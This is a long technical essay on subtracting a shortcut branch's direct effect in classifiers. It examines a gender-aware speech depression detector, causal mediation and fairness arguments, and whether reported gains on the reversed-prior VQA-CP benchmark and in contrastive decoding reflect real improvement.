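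*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the base rate changes differently in each group after training but the signs of the condition stay the same. The exact correction is again one number per group, added to the log-odds. Their formula implies that the cut-offs of 38% and 24% are the most accurate for a population in which half the women and half the men are depressed.

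They also prove that a fixed classifier keeps its true and false positive rates under such a change, but not its rate of positive predictions, which is

base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

With the cut-offs of 38% and 24%, the example detector flags 50.5% of the women and 39.2% of the men in the training set, which gives a disparate impact ratio of 1.29. In a clinic where 30% of both groups were depressed, it would flag 44% of each, for a ratio of 1, although it satisfies equalized odds in both the training set and the clinic.

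#### Cut-offs chosen for fairness

Separate cut-offs are also an established fairness technique. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt et al., 2016) achieves equalized odds by using error rates to set a cut-off for each group, sometimes choosing randomly between two cut-offs. The subtraction method, taken to its limit, instead requires the same strength of evidence from everyone. The two approaches agree when voices are equally informative about depression in women and men. If depression is easier to hear in women, the same standard of evidence will still miss a larger share of depressed men than of depressed women.

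#### How accurate the base rates are

All of this relies on the gender branch giving accurate probabilities. In *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) analyze methods that use a shortcut branch to adjust the main model's training. For two equally common labels, they prove that once the shortcut branch's calibration error passes a threshold, further increases make the corrected model worse. The shortcut branches they examined, which judged pairs of sentences and factual claims, were poorly calibrated.

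A gender branch has an easier task because it only has to estimate two numbers. But the training set is small, so the standard error is about six percentage points for the women's base rate and five for the men's, which makes the cut-offs uncertain too.

Even exact frequencies can be wrong to subtract if the model has learned something different. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) therefore proposes calculating the base rates from the model's own predictions. The divergence loss similarly fits p′ to the combined model's output, but a single constant can only place p′ between 50% and the gender branch's estimate.

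### The error about very negative constants

In their supplement, Niu and colleagues argue that a very large or very small reference constant, which they call c, leaves the language bias in place, so training has to find a value in between. They are right about large positive values but wrong about large negative ones.

In Niu and colleagues' version with three branches, c replaces two outputs, so the subtracted score for an answer is log σ(q + 2c), where q is the question branch's logit for that answer. As c falls, this score goes to minus infinity for every answer. They replace it with the same very negative number for every answer and conclude that subtracting it cannot change the order of the answers.

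The subtracted scores all become very negative, but the differences between them remain almost the same. For very negative x, log σ(x) is almost equal to x, so the subtracted score is close to q + 2c. The 2c is the same for every answer, so only q affects the comparison. Suppose the question branch gives "yellow" a logit of 1 and "green" a logit of −1, and c is −10. The subtracted scores are about −19 and −21, so subtracting them still lowers "yellow" by two points relative to "green", which is the difference between their original logits. If c is +10, both subtracted scores are almost zero, so there is practically no correction.

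The same mistake affects their other fusion function, Harmonic, which multiplies the sigmoids of the branches. The differences in log σ(q) survive there, so a very negative constant gives the strongest correction the formula allows, not the weakest. It may not give the best answers, since full subtraction may also penalize answers that the question rightly makes plausible.

### Deciding by the TIE or the NIE

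RUBi, which deletes its shortcut branch after training, ranks answers by the natural indirect effect (NIE). Niu and colleagues showed that the same is true of Learned-Mixin, Clark and colleagues' method. When the direct input is at its reference value, the shortcut branch gives every answer the same score. As long as the combined score rises with the main model's score, the order of the answers depends only on the main model, so deleting the branch gives the same order.

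For RUBi, the NIE is (z − c) × σ(c), where z is the main model's score. Since σ(c) is positive and the same for every answer, the answer with the largest z has the highest NIE. The TIE uses σ(q) instead of σ(c). Made-up scores for a picture of a green banana and the question "What color is the banana?" show the difference.

| Answer | Main model, z | Question branch, σ(q) | TIE with c = 0 | TIE with c = 2 |
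|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3.2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Green | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Yellow | 2.0 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.00 |

The NIE picks "two", which isn't a color. With c = 2, the TIE picks "green", because the question branch rules out "two" and the subtraction removes the advantage of "yellow". With c = 0, it picks "yellow", because the direct effect in this formula, c × (σ(q) − σ(c)), is then zero for every answer. The subtraction removes nothing, so the TIE ranks the answers by the biased combined score. The TIE can preserve useful context, as Niu and colleagues intended, but depending on c, it can also preserve the bias. They found that replacing the NIE with the TIE made RUBi more accurate on visual questions.

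Learned-Mixin multiplies the shortcut branch's log probabilities by a weight g, which the main model sets for each example, and adds them to the main model's log probabilities. Clark and colleagues introduced the weight after a version without it failed an artificial test. The task was to choose one of three labels for how two sentences relate, and they added a token to the text that hinted at the label. The hint was right nine times out of ten in 80% of the examples and random in the rest, and a second token indicated which kind each example was.

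The shortcut branch received only the hint. On examples with random hints, the main model learned to offset the branch's misleading contribution. When Clark and colleagues used the main model alone on these examples, it gave the hinted label an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model. When they scaled the branch's contribution by a learned weight, g, the weight fell to almost zero on these examples and averaged about 1.9 on the others, and the hinted label's probability rose to 34.5%. Deleting a branch is therefore safe only if the main model has not learned to compensate for it.

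For Learned-Mixin, the TIE is log σ(z) + (g − g*) × log σ(q), where g* is the weight the model would use without its normal input. If g* equals g, the shortcut term disappears and the TIE ranks answers as the NIE does. If g* is larger than g, the correction lowers the ranking of answers that the question favors. Niu and colleagues found that a well-chosen g* improved the results considerably, but their divergence loss did not find it.

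In the depression detector, the NIE flags anyone with a positive v, as the TIE does at ε = 0. If both branches are calibrated, its cut-offs are 44% for women and 36% for men, halfway in log-odds between the cut-offs with no correction and those with the full correction. Statisticians call the difference between the TIE and the NIE the mediated interaction, a term used in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*. If the gender branch's reference output is zero, the gap between the interaction's values for the two labels is u minus the correction. This gap ranges from u to −u as ε falls. It depends on gender and ε but not on the voice, so it comes from the shape of log σ rather than from a difference in how depression sounds in women and men.

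## Whether the subtracted quantity is a causal effect, and whether it is a bias

Hu and colleagues describe what they subtract as the direct causal effect of gender on depression status. This is almost true by definition if it describes the detector, but applying it to people requires assumptions that speech data can hardly support. Even if gender does affect how often people become depressed, a detector that takes this into account may be using medical information rather than showing bias.

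### Effects in a network and effects in a population

Measuring an effect inside a network requires no assumptions about the world, because anyone can run the network twice and compare the outputs. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) measures gender bias in language models this way. It divides the model's probability that "he" follows "The nurse said that" by its probability that "she" does, then calculates the same ratio for "The man said that". The total effect is the second ratio divided by the first, minus 1. If "he" were half as likely as "she" after the nurse prompt and four times as likely after the man prompt, the total effect would be 4 ÷ 0.5 − 1 = 7.

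A clinic could take a woman's recording, change the gender entry to male and run the depression detector again. Hu and colleagues' direct effect instead compares the output when gender is known with the output when it is withheld. The arithmetic is exact, but the fused branch never produces the reference constant ε, so treating ε as its output for "no input" is a convention.

Changing the gender entry can change the diagnosis even after this effect is subtracted. With the base rates and the full correction used earlier, a recording that gets v = −0.4 under either gender entry ends up at −0.16 if the entry is "female" and 0.17 if it is "male", so the detector diagnoses depression only in the second case.

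For an effect in a population, the causal order is different: depression changes people's voices, whereas the detector derives its diagnosis from the voice. González-Pérez, Stensrud and Piccininni (2026), in *On the Choice of Using Raw or Demographically-Corrected Scores*, draw the population graph for tests of memory and thinking. In it, demographic traits affect both the illness and the test score, and the illness affects the score. If a voice recording replaces the test, the voice is a symptom, so it cannot mediate any of gender's effect on the illness.

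The attribute-only branch learns how often the label occurs in each group, whatever the reason, so it estimates neither a direct nor an indirect effect in the population. In the Berkeley data, a branch given only an applicant's sex would learn admission rates of 44.5% for men and 30.3% for women. The method would count the whole 14-point gap as direct, although the natural direct effect for women was practically zero.

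Full subtraction would then do harm, because it would predict admission for anyone whose chance exceeded the average for their sex. Department D admitted 33% of its male applicants and 35% of its female applicants, so it would predict rejection for every man who applied there and admission for every woman. The predictions would depend heavily on sex in a department that treated the sexes almost alike. This happens because choice of department is a cause of admission, so the overall rates already include its influence. When the evidence is a symptom, as with a voice, the same subtraction requires equally strong evidence from women and men.

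### The mediation formula and its conditions

To estimate the natural direct effect (NDE) in a population, Pearl derived the mediation formula:

NDE = sum over m of [E(Y | x, m) − E(Y | x*, m)] × P(m | x*)

Here E(Y | x, m) is the average outcome among people with attribute x and mediator value m, and P(m | x*) is the share of people with attribute x* who have that mediator value. The weighted sum for Berkeley was this formula, with departments as the values of m. The total indirect effect (TIE) has a matching form:

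TIE = sum over m of E(Y | x, m) × [P(m | x) − P(m | x*)]

Both formulas replace counterfactual people with real ones, which is valid only under three conditions.

There must be **no unmeasured confounding**, meaning that no hidden factor affects any two of the attribute, the mediator and the outcome. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020) argue in *Counterfactual fairness* that hidden causes of the attribute are often not a concern, because people usually have the attribute from birth. Hidden causes of the mediator are harder to dismiss. In a study of how doctors diagnose depression, a chronic illness could change a patient's voice and also influence the doctor through the medical file.

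The formula assumes **independence across counterfactual worlds**, meaning that the mediator value a person would have under x* doesn't predict how that person would respond to a given mediator value under x. Suppose half the population would have M = 1 under x*. Suppose also that, under x, half would recover if M were set to 1 and nobody would recover if it were set to 0. The recovery rate in the state Y(x, M(x*)) would be 50% if the two halves are the same people and zero if they don't overlap. The formula gives 25%, which is correct only if membership in one half is independent of membership in the other. An experiment that randomized the attribute and the mediator would have the same expected results in all three cases, so it couldn't show which is true.

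**Overlap.** Every mediator value that occurs in one group must also occur in the other, or there will be nobody to average over when estimating E(Y | x, m). Di Stefano and colleagues express this by requiring that the mediators never reveal the attribute with certainty. The six Berkeley departments meet this requirement, since even department B had 25 female applicants. Voices barely meet it, because a listener can usually tell a woman's voice from a man's. If 99 in 100 voices of a certain kind belonged to women, and all 63 women in Hu and colleagues' training set had such voices, there would on average be fewer than one man to compare them with.

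Overlap can also fail where people would not notice. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which networks accurately recognized patients' race from chest X-rays, though doctors could not. A network still returns a score for a woman's voice labeled "male", but it has had few or no training examples from which to learn what that score should be.

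These conditions matter less when the outcome is the detector's own output. We can check that output for every combination of gender and voice, so the NDE of the gender entry is the average change in output from changing that entry for every woman's recording. The total and indirect effects cannot be computed this way, because they depend on how the same women would sound if they were men.

The formula cannot be applied to the reference state that Hu and colleagues chose, "gender unknown", because there is no group of people with "no gender" whose voices could supply P(m | x*). One can withhold an image or a gender from a program, so "gender unknown" describes the program's information rather than a person. Being neither a woman nor a man is a fact about someone's gender, not a missing entry. The court's question in the employment case is whether the employer would have treated an employee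 of a different race the same way. That question compares two real possibilities, and Hu and colleagues' direct effect does not answer it.

### The spurious effect

An attribute and an outcome can also go together when neither causes the other. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, imagine a company that hires only well-educated applicants, in a society where education makes people less religious. Believers get fewer jobs, although the company never considers religion. Education is a confounder, a common cause of religion and hiring, and Zhang and Bareinboim call the resulting association the spurious effect (SE):

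SE = P(Y(x*) | x) − P(Y(x*) | x*)

The spurious effect compares the two groups' outcomes when both have the attribute value x*. Suppose 80% of the non-believers and 40% of the believers who apply to a company are well educated, and the company hires exactly the well-educated applicants. The two groups' hiring rates then differ by 40 percentage points. Changing an applicant's religion would change neither their education nor the decision, so the total, direct and indirect effects are all zero, and the spurious effect accounts for the whole gap.

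Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the observed gap always splits into spurious, indirect and direct parts, with the direct part measured for the reverse change. In one of their simulations, removing the direct path reduced the gap from 35 points to 28, while removing the spurious path reduced it to 12. In another, the two groups had almost the same outcomes because the direct and indirect effects, each about 80 points, canceled out.

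Hu and colleagues' graph contains no common cause of gender and depression, even though their conclusion calls gender a "confounder". Few things cause a person's gender, but the way a study recruits people can create an association between gender and depression, much as a common cause would. If a study found its women through clinics and its men through advertisements, more of the women would be depressed even if gender had no effect on anyone's mood. The gender branch would learn that difference, and the method would subtract it as a direct effect. The difference would not be a causal effect of gender, though removing it could well be desirable because the next clinic may recruit differently.

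### Bounds when the data do not determine an effect

When hidden causes are possible, many causal models can fit the same data and imply different effects. A researcher can then report the range of effects the data allow, an approach called partial identification. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies it to COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending.

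They first use an algorithm to find causal graphs that fit the data, and discard those that contradict background knowledge, such as graphs in which earlier offenses change a person's race. They represent the hidden causes by variables with a limited number of states, which they prove is enough for categorical data. Their program then samples thousands of models that fit the data, calculates the effect in each, and reports the interval that contains 95% of the results.

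Rho and colleagues estimated the spurious effect of being African-American on having a score above 5 at 23 to 28 points, close to the observed gap of 25. They set the direct and indirect effects to zero because their graph has no causal path from race to the score. Those zeros are assumptions, and different background knowledge could change them.

The other intervals were much wider. The direct effect of being over 30 was between −24 points and just above zero. The spurious effect of age was between −26 and +32, so even its sign is unknown. The indirect effect of being male was between −6 and +17. These results came from a few binary variables. Hu and colleagues describe each voice with 64 or 256 numbers and have data from 142 people, so bounds on a population effect in their setting would probably be too wide to be useful.

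### Whether a base rate is bias or information

Hu and colleagues call the link between gender and depression spurious, but they cite epidemiological evidence that depression is about twice as common in women as in men. If that difference is real, knowing a patient's gender helps a doctor estimate the chance of depression before the patient speaks. Their own data are poorly suited to estimating the size of the difference.

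| | Women depressed | Men depressed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 24 of 63 (38%) | 19 of 79 (24%) | 14 points |
| Test set | 7 of 24 (29%) | 7 of 23 (30%) | −1 point |
| Both | 31 of 87 (36%) | 26 of 102 (25%) | 10 points |

The combined difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so these data are compatible with both no difference and a difference of 20 points.

Some of the difference may also come from the labels, which are based on a questionnaire on which people report their own symptoms. If one in three depressed men denied their symptoms, a true rate of 36% among men would appear as 24%, and most of the gap in the training set would be an artifact. Subtracting the base rate would only partly help, because the fused branch would still learn from depressed men labeled as healthy. A test set labeled the same way would also count correct diagnoses of these men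 as errors.

Whatever part of the direct effect is real may have many causes. Di Stefano and colleagues point out that when a model leaves out a mediator, the mediator's contribution becomes part of the direct effect. Gender might affect depression through hormones, income, caring for relatives or exposure to violence. The detector's graph includes none of these, so the method treats their contributions as direct and removes them together, even though a doctor might have good reason to consider some of them.

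As at Berkeley, someone has to decide which of these influences are legitimate. Plečko and Bareinboim draw on American discrimination law to decide this. The law can allow an employer to use a factor correlated with a protected attribute if the factor is relevant to the job. They also describe a separate legal doctrine that prohibits using the attribute itself in a decision. A detector with separate cut-offs for women and men seems to conflict with that doctrine, even if their purpose is fairness.

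#### The case against removing group differences

Petersen and colleagues argue that medical models can become less fair when designers force them to ignore demographic differences. Their clearest example is breast cancer, which is far more common in women, so a model that reported it equally often in both sexes would have to make mistakes. They cite a proof that, if a classifier flags two groups at the same rate, the groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in prevalence. In Hu and colleagues' training set, the error rates for the two genders would have to add up to at least 14%, for example 7% each.

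This argument applies most strongly to models whose internal features contain no trace of the patient's group. It applies less to the subtraction method, which leaves gender in the fused branch and does not force equal rates of diagnosis. Another objection from Petersen and colleagues does apply, because they value calibrated risk scores, where a given score means the same chance of illness in every group. At full strength, the subtraction flags a man with a 26% chance of depression and passes over a woman with a 36% chance. A clinic with too few follow-up appointments would then give one to the person less likely to need it.

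Ignoring sex can also be unfair to women. Rho and colleagues mention the argument that COMPAS overstates women's risk because women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. They suggest that a direct path from sex to the score might reduce this unfairness.

González-Pérez and colleagues examine the same trade-off in screening for dementia. Older people score lower on such tests even when healthy, so psychologists often correct a score for age. They subtract the average score of healthy people of the same age and divide by the standard deviation. González-Pérez and colleagues prove that, at the same overall false positive rate, the uncorrected score detects at least as many impaired people if three conditions hold:

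- In every age group, a lower score never points to a lower chance of impairment.
- After the correction, healthy people's scores no longer depend on age.
- The ages at which healthy people are more likely to fall below the cut-off are also the ages at which a person with a score at the cut-off is more likely to be impaired.

The third condition is decisive. Age lowers healthy people's scores and also raises the risk of dementia, so a low uncorrected score partly reflects real risk, and the correction removes that information. If the two influences have opposite implications for risk, a second theorem shows that the corrected score is preferable.

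They tested this on 1,317 people, 28% of whom had some cognitive impairment. The data favored the uncorrected score at two cut-offs, but these were lenient, flagging 21% and 51% of healthy people. At three stricter cut-offs, which flagged 10% or fewer, the results were inconclusive. A further analysis favored the uncorrected score at every false positive rate, but it assumed a particular statistical model.

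The correction did better on fairness. González-Pérez and colleagues found that age influenced results on the uncorrected test regardless of impairment, but found no evidence of this after the correction. They caution that such corrections are expected to equalize false positive rates but may not equalize true positive rates.

Age correction removes the effect of age on healthy people's scores, whereas gender subtraction removes the effect of gender on how common the illness is. The loss of accuracy is similar, though. Ranking people by their probability of depression, given both gender and voice, finds the largest number of depressed people for any total number of false alarms. Subtracting the base rates cannot improve on that ranking as long as those rates stay the same.

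The argument for subtraction is therefore strongest when the base rates in the training data are unreliable or do not hold elsewhere, as in Hu and colleagues' test group. In a population where women really are depressed twice as often as men, subtraction lowers accuracy, and one would have to justify that loss by arguing that judging people by their group is harmful.

### Whether sex or race can have a separate direct effect

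*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) raises a more fundamental objection, that sex has no direct effect to separate from the rest. (Lily Hu, its first author, was not involved in the depression study.) Splitting an effect into paths requires modularity, the assumption that one can change each causal mechanism without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex as a social category violates this assumption because many of its supposed effects are part of what it is.

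They illustrate this with religion. A causal graph might show "Catholic" as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in the Pope's infallibility. If the arrows were separate mechanisms, all Catholics could start attending Saturday services at a synagogue and "Catholic" would still mean what it does now. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but the practices together make up the religion, so it makes no sense to ask what Catholicism would cause without them.

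They apply the same reasoning to Berkeley. If part of what it means socially to be a man is that mathematics counts as a male subject, choice of department is not simply a later effect of sex. Holding department fixed therefore removes part of the cause whose effect one wants to measure. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from a review of philosophy and social science. They argue that one often cannot vary social categories in the way counterfactuals require, so the results can mislead in high-stakes decisions.

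Voice raises the same problem. Pitch depends partly on anatomy, but people also learn how women and men are expected to speak. If a way of speaking is part of a person's gender, the distinction between gender and voice in the detector's graph does not clearly exist in society.

One reply is to study how others perceive race or sex instead of the category itself. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses several versions of this reply and a well-known experiment in which researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A detector's gender entry is the equivalent of the name, and anyone can change it. The objection therefore doesn't undermine effects inside the network, but it limits what we can learn about gender from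 them.

Mossé and colleagues consider such replies inadequate because they no longer treat race itself as the cause, and propose modeling race at two levels instead. In their analogy, a bird pecks at anything red. Changing an object from red to blue always changes its specific shade too, such as from crimson to cyan, but the bird still pecks because the object is red. "Red" and "crimson" belong in separate models of the same event, one more detailed than the other. Similarly, race can be a cause in a simple model, while a more detailed model includes the features that make up race. The contradiction arises only when race and those features appear in one graph as cause and effect.

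This works well if the detailed changes that count as a change of race all have about the same effect on the outcome. Someone also has to decide which features make up race, and Mossé and colleagues accept that this involves value judgements. Their proposal makes it reasonable to say that race or sex caused worse treatment, but it offers less support for splitting that effect into direct and indirect parts, because a mediator that helps make up the category no longer belongs in the same graph as the category.

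González-Pérez and colleagues suggest a more practical way to isolate a path. They imagine changing only the component of age that affects the test, such as poorer hearing, rather than age itself. A hearing aid changes that component without changing the person's age or risk of dementia. Researchers could carry out this experiment, so the approach also avoids the untestable assumption about two counterfactual worlds. For a depression detector, they could use software to shift the pitch of a recording, or change only the gender entry, and see whether the diagnosis changes. Each test would measure the effect of one component of gender, not of gender as a whole.

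## Tests on visual questions with reversed answer frequencies

Subtracting the direct effect should help most when a shortcut that worked in training fails on new data. Niu and colleagues tested this case with visual questions whose usual answers change between training and test. Much of the method's reputation comes from their results, but these are harder to interpret than they first seemed, because a program that doesn't use the images can also do well on part of the test.

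### How VQA-CP reverses the answers

VQA v2 is a large collection of questions about photographs, with each question paired with two images that give different answers. In 2018 Aishwarya Agrawal and colleagues rearranged it into a dataset called VQA-CP ("changing priors"). *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) describes how Agrawal's group sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words, such as "what color" or "is there". They then clustered the questions of each type by answer and assigned whole clusters at random to the training set or the test set, while making sure that most words in the test questions also occurred in training.

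The common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. In an example from *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* (Niu and Zhang, 2021), the answer to most "what sports" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "baseball" in the test set. A model that has learned to answer "tennis" whatever the picture shows will usually be wrong there.

### What the subtraction gained

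Niu and colleagues added their branches to UpDn, a standard model that picks out objects in the image and weights them by relevance to the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the VQA-CP test set.

| | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 37.7 | 43.2 | 12.5 | 41.7 |
| Extra branches deleted (NIE) | 47.3 | 72.3 | 12.5 | 43.7 |
| Direct effect subtracted (TIE) | 53.6 | 91.2 | 13.0 | 45.0 |

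Nearly all of the 16-point overall gain comes from yes/no questions. The plain model answered 43% of these correctly, which is worse than random guessing, and accuracy rose to 91%. For the columns to be consistent with each other, yes/no questions must make up about 29% of the test set, so they account for 14 of the 16 points. Accuracy on counting questions barely improved.

The pattern was similar on two other base models. On one of them, S-MRL, accuracy rose from 37.1% to 48.3% without the extra branches and to 55.1% with subtraction. Niu and Zhang later switched off the subtraction in the same trained network, and accuracy fell from 55.1% back to 37.1%.

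The gain also depends on the reference constant. The S-MRL version reached its 55.1% with one constant for all answers. It reached only 38.1% when Niu and colleagues made the constants follow the answer frequencies in the training set, and 27.5% when they let the network learn each constant freely. The plain model's published score is 38.5%, so the first alternative gave no improvement and the second lowered the score by 11 points. They compared these options on the test set, so the same data supported both the choice of constant and the method's reported success.

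Niu and colleagues checked that their method did not overcorrect by retraining it on VQA v2, where training and test answers have similar frequencies. UpDn scored 63.5% with or without the method, while S-MRL dropped from 63.1% to 60.9% with it. A variant of Clark and colleagues' Learned-Mixin lost about seven points in the same check, so Niu and colleagues concluded that their own method was robust.

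### What a guesser can score

Teney and colleagues found that the answer frequencies in VQA-CP's training set are roughly inverted in its test set. If "yes" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, "no" is usually right in the test. A method can exploit this inversion without getting better at interpreting images.

They demonstrated this with a program that is given only the first words of the question. It counts how often each answer occurs for that question type in training, takes the reciprocal of each count, and picks an answer at random with probability proportional to the reciprocals. Suppose 80% of the answers to a yes/no question type are "yes" in training and 20% are "yes" in the test. The program answers "yes" 20% of the time and is right in 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of cases. Using the original frequencies, it would be right in only 32%.

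On the real test set, the inverted guesser answered 83.25% of yes/no questions and 49.30% of number questions correctly. The best scores among the published methods compared were 72.78% and 31.12%. The inverted guesser got almost none of the other questions right, because they have too many possible answers.

Niu and colleagues' model scored 91% on yes/no questions, which is higher than the guesser's score but not by enough to establish that the model reads images well. Always giving the best fixed answer for each question type must score at least as well as drawing answers at random, so a list of 65 answers could score 83% or more. On number questions, their UpDn version scored far below the guesser.

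In another baseline, Teney and colleagues took an ordinary trained model and replaced its highest-scoring answer to every question with its second-highest. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 43% to 82%, and overall accuracy rose slightly.

Two common practices made such exploitation hard to notice. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers used test scores to choose their settings or decide when to stop training. This could unintentionally tune a method to the reversal. Researchers also measured performance on ordinary data by retraining on VQA v2, as Niu and colleagues did. But answer frequencies are much more even in VQA v2, so inverting them has little effect. On its yes/no questions, guessing from the training frequencies scored 65.6% and guessing from the inverted ones scored 64.1%.

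A question branch trained on nearly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers favors neither by much, so subtracting its direct effect changes little. The stable UpDn score on VQA v2 therefore gives little information about how the model trained on VQA-CP would perform on ordinary data.

### What the in-domain results settle

A better check is to hold back part of the VQA-CP training set and test the same trained model on both the held-back questions, which have the same answer frequencies as the rest of the training set, and the reversed test set. Teney and colleagues recommended holding back 8,000 questions. Niu and colleagues did so in their supplement but didn't report a plain model for comparison, so the table uses the nearest substitute, the plain UpDn that Teney's group trained. It also includes one of that group's baselines, a model trained to avoid the correct answer when a question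 is paired with a random image.

| | Training frequencies: all | Training frequencies: yes/no | Reversed: all | Reversed: yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain UpDn | 64.7 | 79.5 | 38.8 | 43.0 |
| Subtraction, sum | 60.3 | 66.3 | 53.6 | 91.2 |
| Subtraction, Harmonic | 65.5 | 79.1 | 49.7 | 74.8 |
| Random-image training | 54.2 | 64.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 |
| Inverted guessing | 24.4 | 55.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 |

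(In the supplement, the reversed scores of two versions seem to have changed places, so the table takes those scores from the main results.)

The version that adds the branches' logits loses about 13 points on yes/no questions when the answer frequencies stay as they were in training. It also scores 25 points higher on the reversed questions than on the ordinary ones, whereas a model that had stopped using the shortcut should do about equally well on both. This version has probably acquired the opposite bias and gives whichever answer was rarer in training too often.

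The Harmonic version, which multiplies the branches' sigmoids, looks much better. It matches the plain model on ordinary questions and gains 11 points on the reversed ones, and its two yes/no scores are close together. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that subtraction can remove a shortcut with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The evidence would be stronger if the same group had also trained a plain model and tested it on the same held-back questions.

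Without the reversed test scores, a developer would probably choose Harmonic, because it does better on the held-back data. A developer who had those scores would choose the sum, which has the higher headline figure. Hu and colleagues used the sum for depression detection.

Teney and colleagues advised judging methods mainly by the "other" questions, which are hard to guess. On these questions in the reversed test, the sum version scored about three points higher than Niu and colleagues' own plain model and about one point higher than deleting the branches did. It also scored higher on held-back "other" questions, with 58.0% against 55.7% for Teney's plain model. Subtraction may therefore have improved how the model answers these questions, but by far less than the overall figures imply.

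Niu and Zhang similarly write in their 2021 paper that many debiasing methods assume that training and test answers are very different or even reversed, and lose accuracy when they are not. To address this, they train a new, plain model on a mixture of the correct labels and the TIE's predictions. They give the TIE more weight on questions where the uncorrected score fits the label better than the TIE does, because the shortcut probably helped there. For S-MRL, this kept accuracy on VQA-CP at 55.2% and raised it on VQA v2 from 60.9% to 63.4%, slightly above the plain model.

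### Later tests

Later comparisons on VQA-CP continued to favor subtraction. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) reports that Niu and colleagues' method scored 10 points lower on VQA-CP than on VQA v2, while large models pretrained on images and text scored at least 22 points lower. Vosoughi and colleagues, whose method also chooses answers by the TIE, reached 60.3% and raised accuracy on number questions to 59.1%. But they tuned their settings by hand and used the test set for validation, which Teney had warned against three years earlier. These results cannot distinguish better use of the image from a better fit to reversed frequencies.

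Tests with other kinds of shift are less favorable. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced VQA-VS, which leaves the training data unchanged and has one ordinary test set and nine shifted ones. Each shifted set collects questions whose answers are rare given some clue, such as the question type, a keyword or an object in the picture. The researchers chose each model's final version using ordinary data, so nobody could tune it to the shift.

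RUBi, a method by Cadene and colleagues, raised its base model's accuracy on VQA-CP from 37.2% to 48.1%. On VQA-VS, it lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set from 62.0% to 59.1% and average accuracy over the shifted sets from 42.7% to 38.7%. It lowered accuracy even on the set built around question types, the shortcut it was designed to remove. *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022) reports that RUBi and two related methods also scored below the plain model on GQA-OOD, another shifted dataset.

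These findings are only indirect evidence about the TIE. Neither study tested Niu and colleagues' method on its new data, and RUBi, which shares the question branch, decides by the NIE. The best results on VQA-VS came from LXMERT, a model with no correction that had been pretrained on many pairs of images and text. It scored 72.2% on ordinary questions and 53.7% on the shifted ones.

#### Subtraction in large multimodal models

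The idea of subtracting one evaluation from another has since moved to large models that describe images and answer questions about them. These models sometimes report objects that are not in the picture. A technique called visual contrastive decoding runs the model twice, with the real image and with a noisy copy, and computes

score = (1 + α) × (logit with the real image) − α × (logit with the noisy image),

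where α sets the strength. The second evaluation here uses a degraded image instead of a reference constant.

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested the technique on a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the answer "yes". With the noisy image, the model mostly answered "no", so subtracting that output pushed the final answers towards "yes". Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% on a subset where the uncorrected model answered "yes" 39% of the time, but fell from 80.9% to 78.0% on another where it answered "yes" 54% of the time. A crude rule that answered "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close reached 89.6% on the first subset.

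Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) confirmed this with a more direct control in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They replaced the subtracted term with a constant, the same for all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave 86.86% accuracy, higher than the uncorrected model (85.49%) and all three subtraction methods they tested. They selected it on the benchmark itself, so this figure is not a fair estimate of a constant's accuracy on new questions, but it shows that the gains required no information about individual images. They also found that the noisy-image correction pushed 96.5% of the false "yes" answers further towards "yes".

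Experiments showed that subtracting the direct effect amounts to moving the cut-off in these models. The second evaluation differs for every question, so it could in principle have helped. In a depression detector with a gender branch, the moved cut-off follows from the design.

### When only the base rates change

The reversed test has a direct counterpart in demographic data. Take the invented example of ambiguous voices from the first section, and suppose a test group has the same numbers of women and men but the base rates are swapped, so that depression is more common among the men. Three detectors that differ only in how they treat ambiguous voices would have these accuracies:

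| Ambiguous speakers flagged | Training base rates | Swapped base rates |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 89.2% | 84.8% |
| Everyone | 86.1% | 86.4% |
| Men only | 84.8% | 88.8% |

The detector that treats women and men alike does better on the swapped group than the one that uses the original shortcut, but the detector with the opposite gender bias does better still. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would choose the detector with the opposite bias and wrongly conclude that it had learned to ignore gender.

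A change less extreme than a reversal is enough to produce a gain. In Hu and colleagues' test group, depression was about equally common in women and men, so the shortcut learned in training had already lost most of its predictive value. Higher accuracy after subtraction could result from that change in frequencies alone.

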